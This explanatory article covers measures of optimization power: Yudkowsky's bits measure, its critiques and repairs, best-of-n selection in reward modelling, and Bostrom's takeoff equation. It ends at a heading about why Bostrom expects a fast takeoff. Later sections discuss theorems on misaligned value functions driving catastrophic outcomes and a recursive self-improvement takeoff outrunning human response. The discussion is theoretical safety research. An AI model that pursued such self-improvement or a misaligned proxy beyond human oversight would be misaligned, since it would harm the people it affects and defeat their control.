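# Optimization power: Yudkowsky's measure in bits and Bostrom's takeoff equation

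## Yudkowsky's measure: how improbable the outcome was, in bits

Optimization power has two meanings in writing about the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined it in 2008 as a measure of how unlikely it was that chance alone would have produced an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. He divided that effort by the difficulty of the task to get the speed at which machine intelligence would grow. Yudkowsky's quantity, the bits measure for short, can be defined using only elementary probability.

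An optimization process is anything that reliably pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high in some ordering. Examples include a person planning a trip, a chess program, and natural selection, which has no mind or plan. Yudkowsky wanted a term that also covered cases where no single agent does the work, such as producing a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science.

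The bits measure needs only a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better one is than another. It does not need a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the differences between them are also meaningful. The ranking must be consistent, however. Biologists find cases where gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, and a population that goes through this cycle is not moving up any consistent ranking.

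The baseline distribution is the set of probabilities the outcomes would have if no optimizer were acting. A bit here is a factor of two in improbability, so an event with a chance of 1/2 is worth one bit, an event with a chance of 1/4 is worth two, and each further halving adds one more.

### From a Toyota Corolla to a formula

The measure already appears in full in Yudkowsky's *Optimization*, a blog post of September 13, 2008, which uses a car as its first example. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that do run are worse than the Corolla. For example, shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always produce a car without working air conditioning. Faster and safer cars exist, but arrangements at least as good as the Corolla are still a tiny fraction of all the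 possible ones. The smaller that fraction, the more optimization went into the car.

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes and give each its probability under the baseline.
2. Rank them by the preference ordering of the process under study.
3. Take the outcome that actually happened, x, and add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome that ranks level with x or above it.
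4. Take the logarithm of that sum to base 2 and reverse the sign.

As a formula:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, under the baseline)

Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline. If a process achieves the second best, the baseline probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, or 1/4, so the process scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits, and the worst scores 0 because an outcome at least that good was certain. Twenty bits correspond to a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, which Yudkowsky rounds in his rule of thumb that an optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a target that is one in a million.

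The logarithm is a convenience, but it is hard to do without because it keeps very large numbers manageable. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the longer treatment he posted on October 27, 2008, Yudkowsky pointed out that most optimization processes produce results far less likely than one in a trillion. For example, a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. On the logarithmic scale, a trillion to one is only about 40 bits.

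The October post also made the baseline more explicit. In September Yudkowsky had spoken of the volume of the state space, and he simply counted outcomes when they were separate. In October he described the score as how surprised one would be by the result if one assumed no optimization process was present, which requires the probabilities that outcomes would have had without one. The two methods can give different scores. If the two best of the eight outcomes in the earlier example would together have happened half the time with nobody trying, the second best is worth 1 bit instead of 2. Anyone computing a score therefore has to say what would have happened without optimization, and much of the later argument about the measure concerns that choice.

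Two days later, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why he measured the rarity of outcomes instead of expected utility, which decision theory already provided. Adding 3 to every number in a utility function, or multiplying every number by 5, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, so the function has no natural zero or unit. One can therefore compare a mind's average utility on Monday with its average on Tuesday, but not with the average of a mind that wants something else. Rarity can be compared across minds with different goals, because a one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits whether the process was aiming for paperclips or poems.

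The ranking is not enough when a plan could lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. Judging the plan then requires a utility function, and Yudkowsky proposed measuring the fraction of possible plans whose expected utility is at least that of the chosen plan. This variant depends on the observer's estimate of what each plan would lead to. An observer who faces a mind with better estimates will score its plans too low, and *Optimization* suggests that the main sign of this error is that the mind keeps doing better on average than the observer expected.

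### When bits add

One advantage of a logarithmic scale is that scores on separate tasks can be added. Suppose a process faces two tasks, each with eight equally likely outcomes, and achieves the second-best outcome on the first (2 bits) and the best on the second (3 bits). If the baseline treats the tasks as independent, the chance of doing at least as well on both is 2/8 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits.

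The calculation assumes not only that the tasks are independent, but also that "at least as good" means at least as good on each task separately, so that success on one can never make up for failure on the other. Most real preferences allow trade-offs. If each task is marked from 1 to 8 and joint outcomes are ranked by total marks, the process above has a total of 7 + 8 = 15. Three of the 64 joint outcomes reach 15 or more, because best on the first task and second best on the second is now just as good. The score drops to about 4.4 bits. The drop is much larger for a lopsided result. The separate scores for a best and a worst outcome add up to 3 bits, but 36 of the 64 joint outcomes have a total at least as high, so the joint score is about 0.8 bits. Whenever doing better on one task never lowers the joint ranking, adding the separate scores gives either the right number or one that is too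 high.

Because bits are added, the total also grows with repetition. A machine that always leaves an eight-state puzzle in its best state scores 3 bits per run and 300 bits over a hundred runs, without getting any better at puzzles. The total measures how much optimization was done, so one would describe the machine's ability by its average per run.

### Best-of-n selection and KL divergence

The simplest optimizer draws at random several times and keeps the best result. Machine-learning researchers routinely use the same procedure but score it slightly differently.

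If you draw 1,024 outcomes from the baseline and keep the highest-ranked, its score averages about 10.8 bits, slightly more than log₂ 1,024, which is 10. For a large space of outcomes without ties, the mean score of the best of n draws is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / ln 2, which exceeds log₂ n by about 0.83 when n is large. The excess comes from lucky runs, such as one that lands on a one-in-a-million outcome and scores about 20 bits. Unlucky runs don't fall far enough below 10 often enough to offset them.

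In machine learning, this procedure is called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model (a program trained to predict which responses people would prefer) rates them, and the system returns the top-rated one. Researchers quantify the strength of this selection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the distribution before selection and q the distribution after it, the divergence of q from p is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outcomes y drawn from q. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

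The bits measure and KL divergence agree when a process guarantees an outcome above some threshold and otherwise leaves things to chance. For example, if a process guarantees one of the top two of eight equally likely outcomes, each of those two has probability 1/2 instead of 1/8. The ratio is 4, so the KL divergence is 2 bits, the same as the bits measure for reaching that threshold. But best-of-n selection doesn't guarantee any threshold. With 1,024 draws, there is still a 37% chance that none falls in the top 1/1,024 of the baseline, so the KL divergence is less than the 10 bits for reaching that threshold. The standard formula, ln n − (n−1)/n nats, gives 5.93 nats for n = 1,024, or about 8.6 bits.

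| Draws (n) | Bits measure, average | KL divergence, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| 1,024 | 10.8 | 8.6 |

The two measures differ most clearly in the first row, where a single random draw involves no selection. KL divergence measures the change in the whole distribution, so it is zero. The bits measure still averages 1.4, because it scores the particular outcome drawn, and some draws are good by chance.

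Neither column depends on what the ranking is about, as long as ties and repeats are rare. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) relies on this when comparing how different reward models go wrong when a system selects for high ratings. It draws 256 responses to each prompt and works out what best-of-n selection would return for smaller n. It cites the formula to argue that all the reward models "face the same optimization pressure at a given n". The phrase "optimization pressure" and the quantity it refers to are both close to Yudkowsky's.

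Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although much of the literature had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely, one better than the other. However many samples one draws, selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of 1 bit. The formula's value keeps growing with n, and at 1,024 draws it is more than eight times the true divergence. The bits measure correctly gives 1 bit in this case, because the better output had a chance of 1/2. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the samples. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. The error is usually negligible for paragraph-length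 text, where any exact wording is extremely improbable, but not for yes-or-no answers, where an equal n need not mean equal pressure.

### What Yudkowsky wanted the measure for

Yudkowsky said in both posts that optimization power can't be calculated exactly outside small formal domains, and he did not expect anyone to compute it for a car company. He meant the measure as a standard, like Bayesian updating and expected utility maximization, which nobody can carry out exactly in real life either, but which define the ideal that practical methods approximate.

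One use of the score is as evidence that an optimizer is at work. A high score means the outcome would be very surprising without an optimizer, so seeing it should raise our confidence that there is one. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against an optimizer, and that an optimizer, if present, would be sure to do at least this well. An outcome worth 20 bits changes the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favor. The second assumption matters, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. If every optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, then an outcome worth only 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The score measures only how likely such an outcome is by chance, so we also need to estimate how likely it would be with an optimizer.

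Audiences sometimes told Yudkowsky that this argument sounded like the creationist claim that shaking atoms together could never assemble a rabbit. He replied that creationists are right about the atoms but wrong to think that chance is the only alternative to design. Natural selection is an optimization process because it keeps some mutations and discards others. The rabbit's high score is evidence for an optimization process, but not necessarily for a designer.

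A harder problem is that one can invent a preference to fit any outcome. Any exact sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so if one supposes that a mind wanted the sequence that came up, one can credit it with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's answer draws on the Minimum Message Length principle, a version of Occam's razor under which the best theory is the one that minimizes the combined length of the theory and the data described with its help. Specifying the sequence the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips. Assuming a goal therefore doesn't shorten the message, and one should drop the assumption.

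A shorter description is also not always enough to justify attributing a goal. A coin that lands heads every time can be described as wanting to land heads, but "it always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't mention wanting. Describing a process by its goal is useful when someone can predict where it will end up but not how it will get there. Yudkowsky's standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An amateur who plays it can be confident of losing but can't predict the moves. Billiard balls are the opposite case, since normally the only way to know where they will stop is to work out every collision. On this account, whether to treat something as pursuing goals (the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance") depends partly on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being from the mechanics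 of the brain, without needing to mention what the person wants.

When the goals are unknown, the observer must use some of the evidence to infer them and some to infer how powerful the process is. The hypothesis that the process is optimizing must then improve predictions of the remaining evidence enough to justify its added complexity. Sometimes the observer doesn't need to infer the final goal. An explorer who found flexible high-temperature superconducting cables in an alien wreck could tell that they were a superb way of moving electricity, and infer optimization from that, without knowing what the electricity was for.

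Yudkowsky also connects the measure to thermodynamics. He imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed and is equally likely to be in either position. Forcing it into the position that saves the world counts as 1 bit of optimization. By the second law, this cannot reduce total entropy, so one bit of disorder has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a single photon of waste heat that flies off into space. The part of the universe that anyone cares about has still become more orderly, because nobody cares about the photon. He concludes that optimization is possible only because preferences are selective in this way. A being that cared equally about every detail of every particle would have nowhere to put the disorder, so it could never make a net gain.

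The measure does not capture how impressive a feat looks to a human observer, and Yudkowsky insisted that it should not. People take their own abilities as the baseline, so a solution they see at once seems probable and earns no credit, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress, because programs still fell short of what any person finds obvious and their achievements were therefore dismissed. Credit also depends on what is counted as the feat. Deep Blue's programmers saw the machine as a single feat, completed when they finished the program, but the program has to search afresh in every game. In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky discussed a program that provably plays perfect checkers. Some would deny that it optimizes anything because it follows a fixed recipe, much as water runs downhill. He considered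 it the most powerful optimizer possible in its domain, though perhaps not the most efficient. He argued that impressiveness is a complicated quantity that depends a good deal on human psychology, and that it should be defined in terms of optimization power, not the other way round.

### Intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization

The checkers program shows why optimization power cannot be the same thing as intelligence. It is unbeatable at checkers but useless at everything else, and its score does not account for the resources it used to win. At the end of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds requirements for breadth and for resource use.

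"Cross-domain" rules out specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a bee cannot build a dam. A human who has watched both can learn to do either, and can also build things no animal has built.

"Efficient" means relative to the resources used. Yudkowsky recalled a senior AI researcher who proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this treated the resources a system uses as if they were its results. In *Optimization* he suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. By that standard evolution is stupid. It has produced butterflies, which engineers have not, but it needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and engineers are catching up with a tiny fraction of those resources.

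Robin Hanson, an economist who debated these questions with Yudkowsky at length, objected that dividing by resources made little sense. He proposed asking how output varies with each input, as economists do with a production function. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky largely gave up the division. He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are identical, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. A comparison with random guessing supports his judgment. Random guessing would hit a 40-bit target in about a trillion tries, so at one operation per guess the first mind has done no better than chance. An 80-bit target would take about 10^24 random guesses, and the second mind needed only two trillion operations.

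He called the division "handwaving", a reminder to pay attention to resources, and fell back on the more modest claim that one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and that some pairs of minds may have no ranking. He did not adopt Hanson's alternative, a production function, because it requires a given list of inputs and a way of valuing them, usually market prices. Yudkowsky wanted to be able to ask how intelligent a whole economy is, including its prices. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) later restated the verbal definition for an academic audience, describing intelligence as an agent's capacity to steer the world toward what it prefers, across many domains, relative to the resources it uses.

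## Objections to the bits measure and attempts to repair it

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, objected in 2008 that the score in *Measuring Optimization Power* does not depend on the number of trials a process needs. He said it looked like a function of the size of the search space, and asked why anyone would call that a "power" rather than a "factor". Even a simple program can get the highest possible score by exhaustive search, because trying every possibility eventually finds the best one.

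### Effort and difficulty

Tyler returned to the point in 2012, when the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power* whether a fully defined measure existed. Armstrong replied that the score depends on the outcome a process actually brings about, so it already accounts for the resources used in thinking. For example, an AI that spends a year on exhaustive search and is then smashed achieves nothing and scores about zero. Tyler conceded that such limits can be built into the environment, but said they must be stated, because ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it will get different scores. Armstrong answered by attaching the score to a whole system, including the agent's code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract.

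This makes the score well defined, but a task can still score high without being hard. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader called Toby compared two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million bits that are all the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though this task takes talent and the first takes only a few lines of code.

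Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to a mind that sees the short solution at once, and that it would be the harder of the two for someone who had to submit random guesses to a black box. That is true, but few interesting optimizers guess at random. A commenter on Armstrong's post made the same objection using two tasks that are equally likely to be solved by luck. One is to find the y that makes x + y equal z, which takes only subtraction. The other is to find values that make a logical formula true, which no known method can always do in time that grows only polynomially with the formula's length. A pocket calculator and a machine that could solve every such formula quickly would get the same score.

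The preference ordering also limits the score. Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain fair coin not land heads on its next flip. One reader pointed out that the AI can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell of machinery around the sun to make sure the coin is gone.

### Tail probabilities as evidence

Yudkowsky wrote that his quantity "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". The commenter who gave the example of the 100-bit optimizer thought this repeated the mistake behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Bayesian updating uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result if there is an optimizer divided by its probability if there isn't.

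In the 100-bit example the two point in opposite directions, but the commenter also identified a case where the objection doesn't matter. If an optimizer is equally likely to reach any number of bits, then each extra bit doubles the odds in favor of an optimizer, because it halves the probability of getting the result by chance. Yudkowsky's claim needs that assumption or something close to it.

### A world without the optimizer

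Every version of the score needs probabilities for a world with no optimizer in it. Alex Altair, who has worked on formal definitions of optimization since 2012, asked that year whether the optimizer's matter in such a world is gone, is present but idle, or never existed. The question is hard to answer for an AI in a box and harder for natural selection or a forest fire. One reader suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. Altair objected that noise can be destructive, since a car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driver sits still. A competent driver would score very differently against those two baselines.

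Abram Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, found the baseline artificial for a related reason. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The measure scores the friend against a baseline of random turns at each intersection. This baseline conflicts with Yudkowsky's beliefs, because he expects to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. To use it, he would have to forget that the friend is trying to get there while keeping everything else he knows. Demski suspected that any general procedure for this kind of forgetting would need to include an "agency detector". If so, the measure can only be used to check things already suspected of being agents.

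Garrett Baker raised a similar worry in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and co-authors' 2023 review of the proposals. Baker thought it strange that learning more about how an agent works should make its results count as less optimized. Altair answered that the measure is conditional by design, so an observer who knows there is an optimizer can still work out how surprising a result would be without one.

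MacDermott replied with the example of a room-tidying robot. If you think the probability that the room would stay untidy without the robot is 2,047 in 2,048, and the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. None of those bits come from ignorance about the robot, and becoming surer that the room would otherwise stay untidy raises the score. Anyone who objects to counterfactuals can instead run an experiment, setting up the room the same way twice and recording what happens with the robot and without it.

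This answers Baker's worry for robots in rooms, but it helps little with evolution or an economy, where nobody can run the second trial. The score also still depends heavily on circumstances. Another commenter noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person with the same tastes and talents scores more bits for getting one in the desert. In this commenter's view, choosing the right default distribution was "the entire problem", because those probabilities already contain most of what we want to know about how hard a goal is to reach.

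### Counting how much better

Armstrong objected in 2012 that a solution could take ten thousand more bits to find than the human one and still be only a tiny bit better, in which case the AI that found it is nothing to fear. Some readers considered this a virtue of the measure, because if half of all solutions are already worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, the problem has little room for improvement, and that is no fault of the optimizer. The reverse case, in which a process scores few bits but does a lot of good, is more troubling. A process that reliably prevents a disaster with a one-in-four chance of happening scores 0.42 bits, whether the disaster is a dropped plate or a nuclear war.

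The obvious repair is to use utilities, but they have no natural zero or unit. A score that changes when someone shifts or rescales them therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero or unit. Two of the best-known proposals have this flaw.

Altair's 2012 proposal starts from the rate at which expected utility rises. He wanted the score to have the same sign as that rate, and he wanted constant optimization power to mean exponential growth, as in a process that reinvests its gains. So he divided the rate by the absolute value of expected utility. Doubling every utility leaves this score unchanged, but adding a constant to every utility changes it. A rise from 2 to 3 scores 0.5, while the same rise after adding 10, from 12 to 13, scores about 0.08. Altair himself found the absolute value ad hoc and thought it odd that the score becomes infinite when expected utility is zero. He wondered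 whether having no resources might serve as a natural zero.

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth described optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. The code comes from the utility function. Give each outcome x a probability proportional to 2^u(x), then use the code that is most efficient for those probabilities, so that good outcomes have short descriptions. The description of x takes a constant number of bits minus u(x). Minimizing the average length is therefore the same thing as maximizing expected utility, at least when the number of outcomes is finite. (Infinite worlds need a limiting argument.)

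Because the equivalence is exact, it cannot supply a unit of measurement. MacDermott and co-authors observed that the number of bits saved equals the number of units of utility gained. If every utility is multiplied by ten, the same action saves ten times as many bits.

MacDermott and co-authors proposed a repair. Their score is minus the logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility counted upward from the worst possible outcome. Adding a constant to the utilities or rescaling them does not change the score, but adding an outcome that has no chance of happening can. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. The best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits. Now add a fourth outcome that is extremely bad and has zero probability. Utility is then counted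 from a much lower point, which makes the three original outcomes almost equal in value. The share falls to about 1/3 and the score rises to about 1.58 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's original measure. MacDermott and co-authors thought that adding such an outcome could make the score arbitrarily low, but their formula raises it. A change in either direction is a defect, because the achievement is the same.

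### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

In August 2023 MacDermott and co-authors changed their approach. Instead of proposing another formula, they wrote down what a good one should do and asked what was left. Their measure compares the distribution of outcomes after an action with the baseline distribution, given a utility function. It should meet six conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
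2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves it unchanged.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the baseline.
5. Of two results, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. The score for a gamble between two results is the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should not be expected utility under another name.

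The bits measure fails the first, fourth and fifth conditions. In the earlier example, with outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, a process that always delivers the 3 scores 0.58 bits, because chance would do at least as well two times in three. A process that delivers 0 or 4 with even odds scores nothing half the time and 1.58 bits the other half, for an average of 0.79. The gamble scores higher than the reliable process, although its expected utility is lower (2 against 3). Chance alone averages 0.72 bits, so the measure also rates the reliable process below no process at all.

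Their theorem is that any measure meeting all six conditions is the expected value of the original utility function, rescaled and shifted so that the baseline scores zero. In the proof, the sixth condition makes the score of a distribution an average of the scores of single outcomes, and the fifth makes those averages rank every gamble exactly as expected utility does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result on when preferences over gambles have a utility function, then implies that the outcome scores can differ from the utilities only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The fourth condition fixes the constant, leaving free only the multiplier, which may depend on the baseline and the utility function.

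One could, for instance, divide the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes, or by the baseline's standard deviation, as a commenter had suggested. MacDermott and co-authors did not rule out that a cleverer multiplier would be illuminating, but they took the theorem as moderately strong evidence against it. The conditions also need an exception for someone who is indifferent among all outcomes. Without it they contradict each other, because as every utility shrinks toward zero, the second condition requires the score to stay the same, while the first and fourth together require it to go to zero.

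One commenter objected to the conditions, asking why holding someone up at gunpoint and getting away with it should count as less optimization than taking a menial job that pays more, when the robbery is surely harder. The reply was that one may want to give credit only for useful optimization. That is a reasonable aim, but it differs from Yudkowsky's, because his bits measure how rare a result is, while the fourth and fifth conditions require a measure that tracks how desirable it is.

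The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the sixth condition. His measure starts with disturbance, which is how much an action changes the probabilities, for better or worse, as measured by KL divergence. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved, so any disturbance beyond that minimum adds nothing. If the action lowers expected utility below the baseline, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the baseline.

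The table applies the proposals to the same three outcomes. The second column leaves things to chance.

| Measure | Chance alone | Always 3 | 0 or 4, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, bits | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| MacDermott and co-authors, utility share in bits | 0.27 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Altair, relative change | 0 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| Wentworth, bits saved | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
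| Garrabrant, bits | 0 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's figure for a guaranteed utility of 3 is low because a much smaller change in the probabilities also gives an expected utility of 3. That change lowers the chance of getting 0 from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the chance of getting 4 to 1/2.

His measure gives an infinite score for making the best outcome, the 4, certain. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and the definition as written averages over the baseline. No other distribution does as well as certainty of the 4, which gives zero probability to two outcomes that are possible under the baseline, so the divergence is infinite. With the order reversed, certainty of the 4 scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which again is Yudkowsky's number. Without the sixth condition, single outcomes also no longer have scores, so one can score a policy or a plan but not a particular car.

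### Doing without utilities, or without a baseline

Altair came to think that the search for a utility-based measure was a mistake, and that optimization is just a system's state moving up an ordering. Utility functions belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. If five states are ranked from A (worst) to E (best), an agent might have to choose between a gamble with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and one with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To do so, it has to decide how much better E is than D. Natural selection produces mutations, and some of the carriers die, without any such choice being made.

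*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, which came out of a research program in 2024, argues that whoever measures the process will face the choice anyway. Most real environments are partly random, so comparing two optimizers means comparing gambles. Time causes a similar problem, because a system passes through many states and their ranks cannot be averaged. One can use the best state, the worst, or some point in between, but each option rewards different behavior. Converting ranks into bits allows averaging, but the bits then act as a reward function, so the measure no longer depends on the ordering alone. This hidden reward function can produce results like the preference for the gamble over the sure 3. On the problem of time, Altair replied that only the latest state counts, since anything an agent values about the past will show up in its present memory.

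Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines an optimizing system as one that tends to end up in a small set of target states from any of a much larger set of starting states, and that gets back on course when disturbed along the way. One can test for this by disturbing the system and watching what happens, without having to imagine the system absent or identify which part is the optimizer. The test shows whether a system optimizes and how robustly, but it does not yet provide a score for ranking different systems, such as a chess program and a beaver.

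Convergence also occurs in systems that few people would call optimizers, such as a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. The research group Dovetail accepts this consequence in its page *Defining optimization*, calling such systems boring optimizers and agents the interesting kind. The page also lists a bottle cap as a difficult case, since capping a bottle of water drastically reduces the number of places the water can end up, yet hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer. According to the page, there is currently no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

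### Optimizing strength as a parameter

Two papers from 2026 do not use such a measure. They treat the strength of optimization as a parameter that can be increased, and prove what happens to people whose values the optimizer gets slightly wrong.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call the number k. At k = 0, the initial distribution over states of the world is unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of the agent's target never falls, and as k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on states where the target is near its maximum. One example multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the agent's value for x, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

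They illustrate the danger with a railway junction that has four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. The expected human value is 0.5 if all four settings are equally likely at the start. It falls to about 0.26 under the exponential formula at k = 10, and to almost nothing at k = 100.

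The theorems concern how closely an agent's values must match human values to rule out "catastrophic" value functions. A value function is catastrophic if optimizing it drives expected human value to its minimum as k grows, whatever the starting distribution and optimizer. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, allowing an error about a single state is enough to admit a catastrophic value function. If people consider some states perfect and their values take at least three levels, a catastrophic value function is possible only if the permitted errors cover all of those states and one more. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world no limit on the error, however strict, rules out catastrophic value functions, because one can add an arbitrarily thin spike of value at the worst point.

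A further theorem covers agents that care about everything people care about but weigh those things differently, such as a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction. For such agents, partial catastrophe is possible exactly when people place a low value on some state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. All of these theorems show that bad value functions exist, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one.

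In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a parameter λ, which they call optimization pressure. Their agent chooses a distribution over policies that maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a harmless default. The proxy is an imperfect version of what the designer wants. The default consists of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. A low λ keeps the agent close to the default.

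Under their "Goldilocks' Law", however few bits of information the designer supplies, there is some proxy and some λ above zero at which the agent does better than the default, provided only that some of the default policies have a chance of turning out better than others. The law does not give a method for finding the right λ.

A companion theorem removes the restraint and lets the agent maximize the proxy. For the result to stay above a safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least a certain amount of information about the designer's true preferences. This minimum is a KL factor, which grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome, divided by the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. If the threshold is 0.5, a poorly aimed optimizer would get about 0.01, and no outcome can be achieved with probability above one in a million, the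 proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of this information. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption to allow groups of outcomes with identical values, and argue that the requirement would usually remain enormous.

Neither k nor λ is a measure in Yudkowsky's sense. Doubling every value in the agent's target has the same effect as doubling k in the exponential formula, and the same is true of the proxy reward and λ, so both parameters still depend on an arbitrary unit, as the utility-based measures did. This doesn't affect these proofs, which need only the limit of very strong optimization or the existence of some suitable setting, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to measure k in a real system.

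## Bostrom's equation for the speed of an AI takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines optimization power, or applied effort, as design effort weighted by its quality. He uses the concept in chapter 4, where he asks how long a machine of roughly human intelligence would take to become superintelligent.

He calls this transition the takeoff. It begins when a machine matches a representative adult with access to current information and technology, and ends when its abilities vastly exceed those of all humanity combined. Both human standards are fixed at 2014 levels. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff could give governments time to try out policies and negotiate treaties. In a fast one, people might notice nothing until it was over, so the outcome would depend on what they had prepared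 beforehand. Bostrom concedes that no change this large has happened that quickly, but still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable.

### Effort, recalcitrance and crossover

The speed of a takeoff depends on how much effort goes into improving the system and how readily the system responds. Bostrom calls the inverse of this responsiveness recalcitrance, and writes:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment, O is applied effort and R is recalcitrance. Doubling the effort doubles that rate, and doubling the recalcitrance halves it. If a team doubles in size but works less than twice as fast, the equation holds only because recalcitrance has gone up.

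Effort can come from several places, so Bostrom splits it:

O = O_system + O_project + O_world

O_system is the system's work on itself, and O_project is the work of the team building it. O_world covers only the outside work that reaches the system, such as better chips or published algorithms. For a completely isolated project, O_world is about zero, even though the project's computers and scientific concepts took the rest of the world centuries to develop.

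Crossover is the point at which O_system exceeds the other two terms combined. A more capable system contributes little to its own next improvement before crossover, but afterward most of the effort comes from the system, so each gain in capability adds substantially to the effort behind the next.

The researcher Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, used Google to show how far an ordinary organization is from crossover. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014) she supposed that Google made its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would be near crossover if its employees relied on its products for nearly everything, so that making the products 10% better made the employees almost 10% more productive.

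In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), written during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had proposed testing for this kind of feedback by asking whether a process would speed up if it received a sudden gift of its own output. He guessed that chip designers at Intel who received computers from ten years in the future would double chip performance in perhaps 17 months instead of 18. If the designers were themselves software running on those chips, chips 64 times as fast would make them work 64 times as fast.

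### Why Bostrom expects a fast or moderate takeoff

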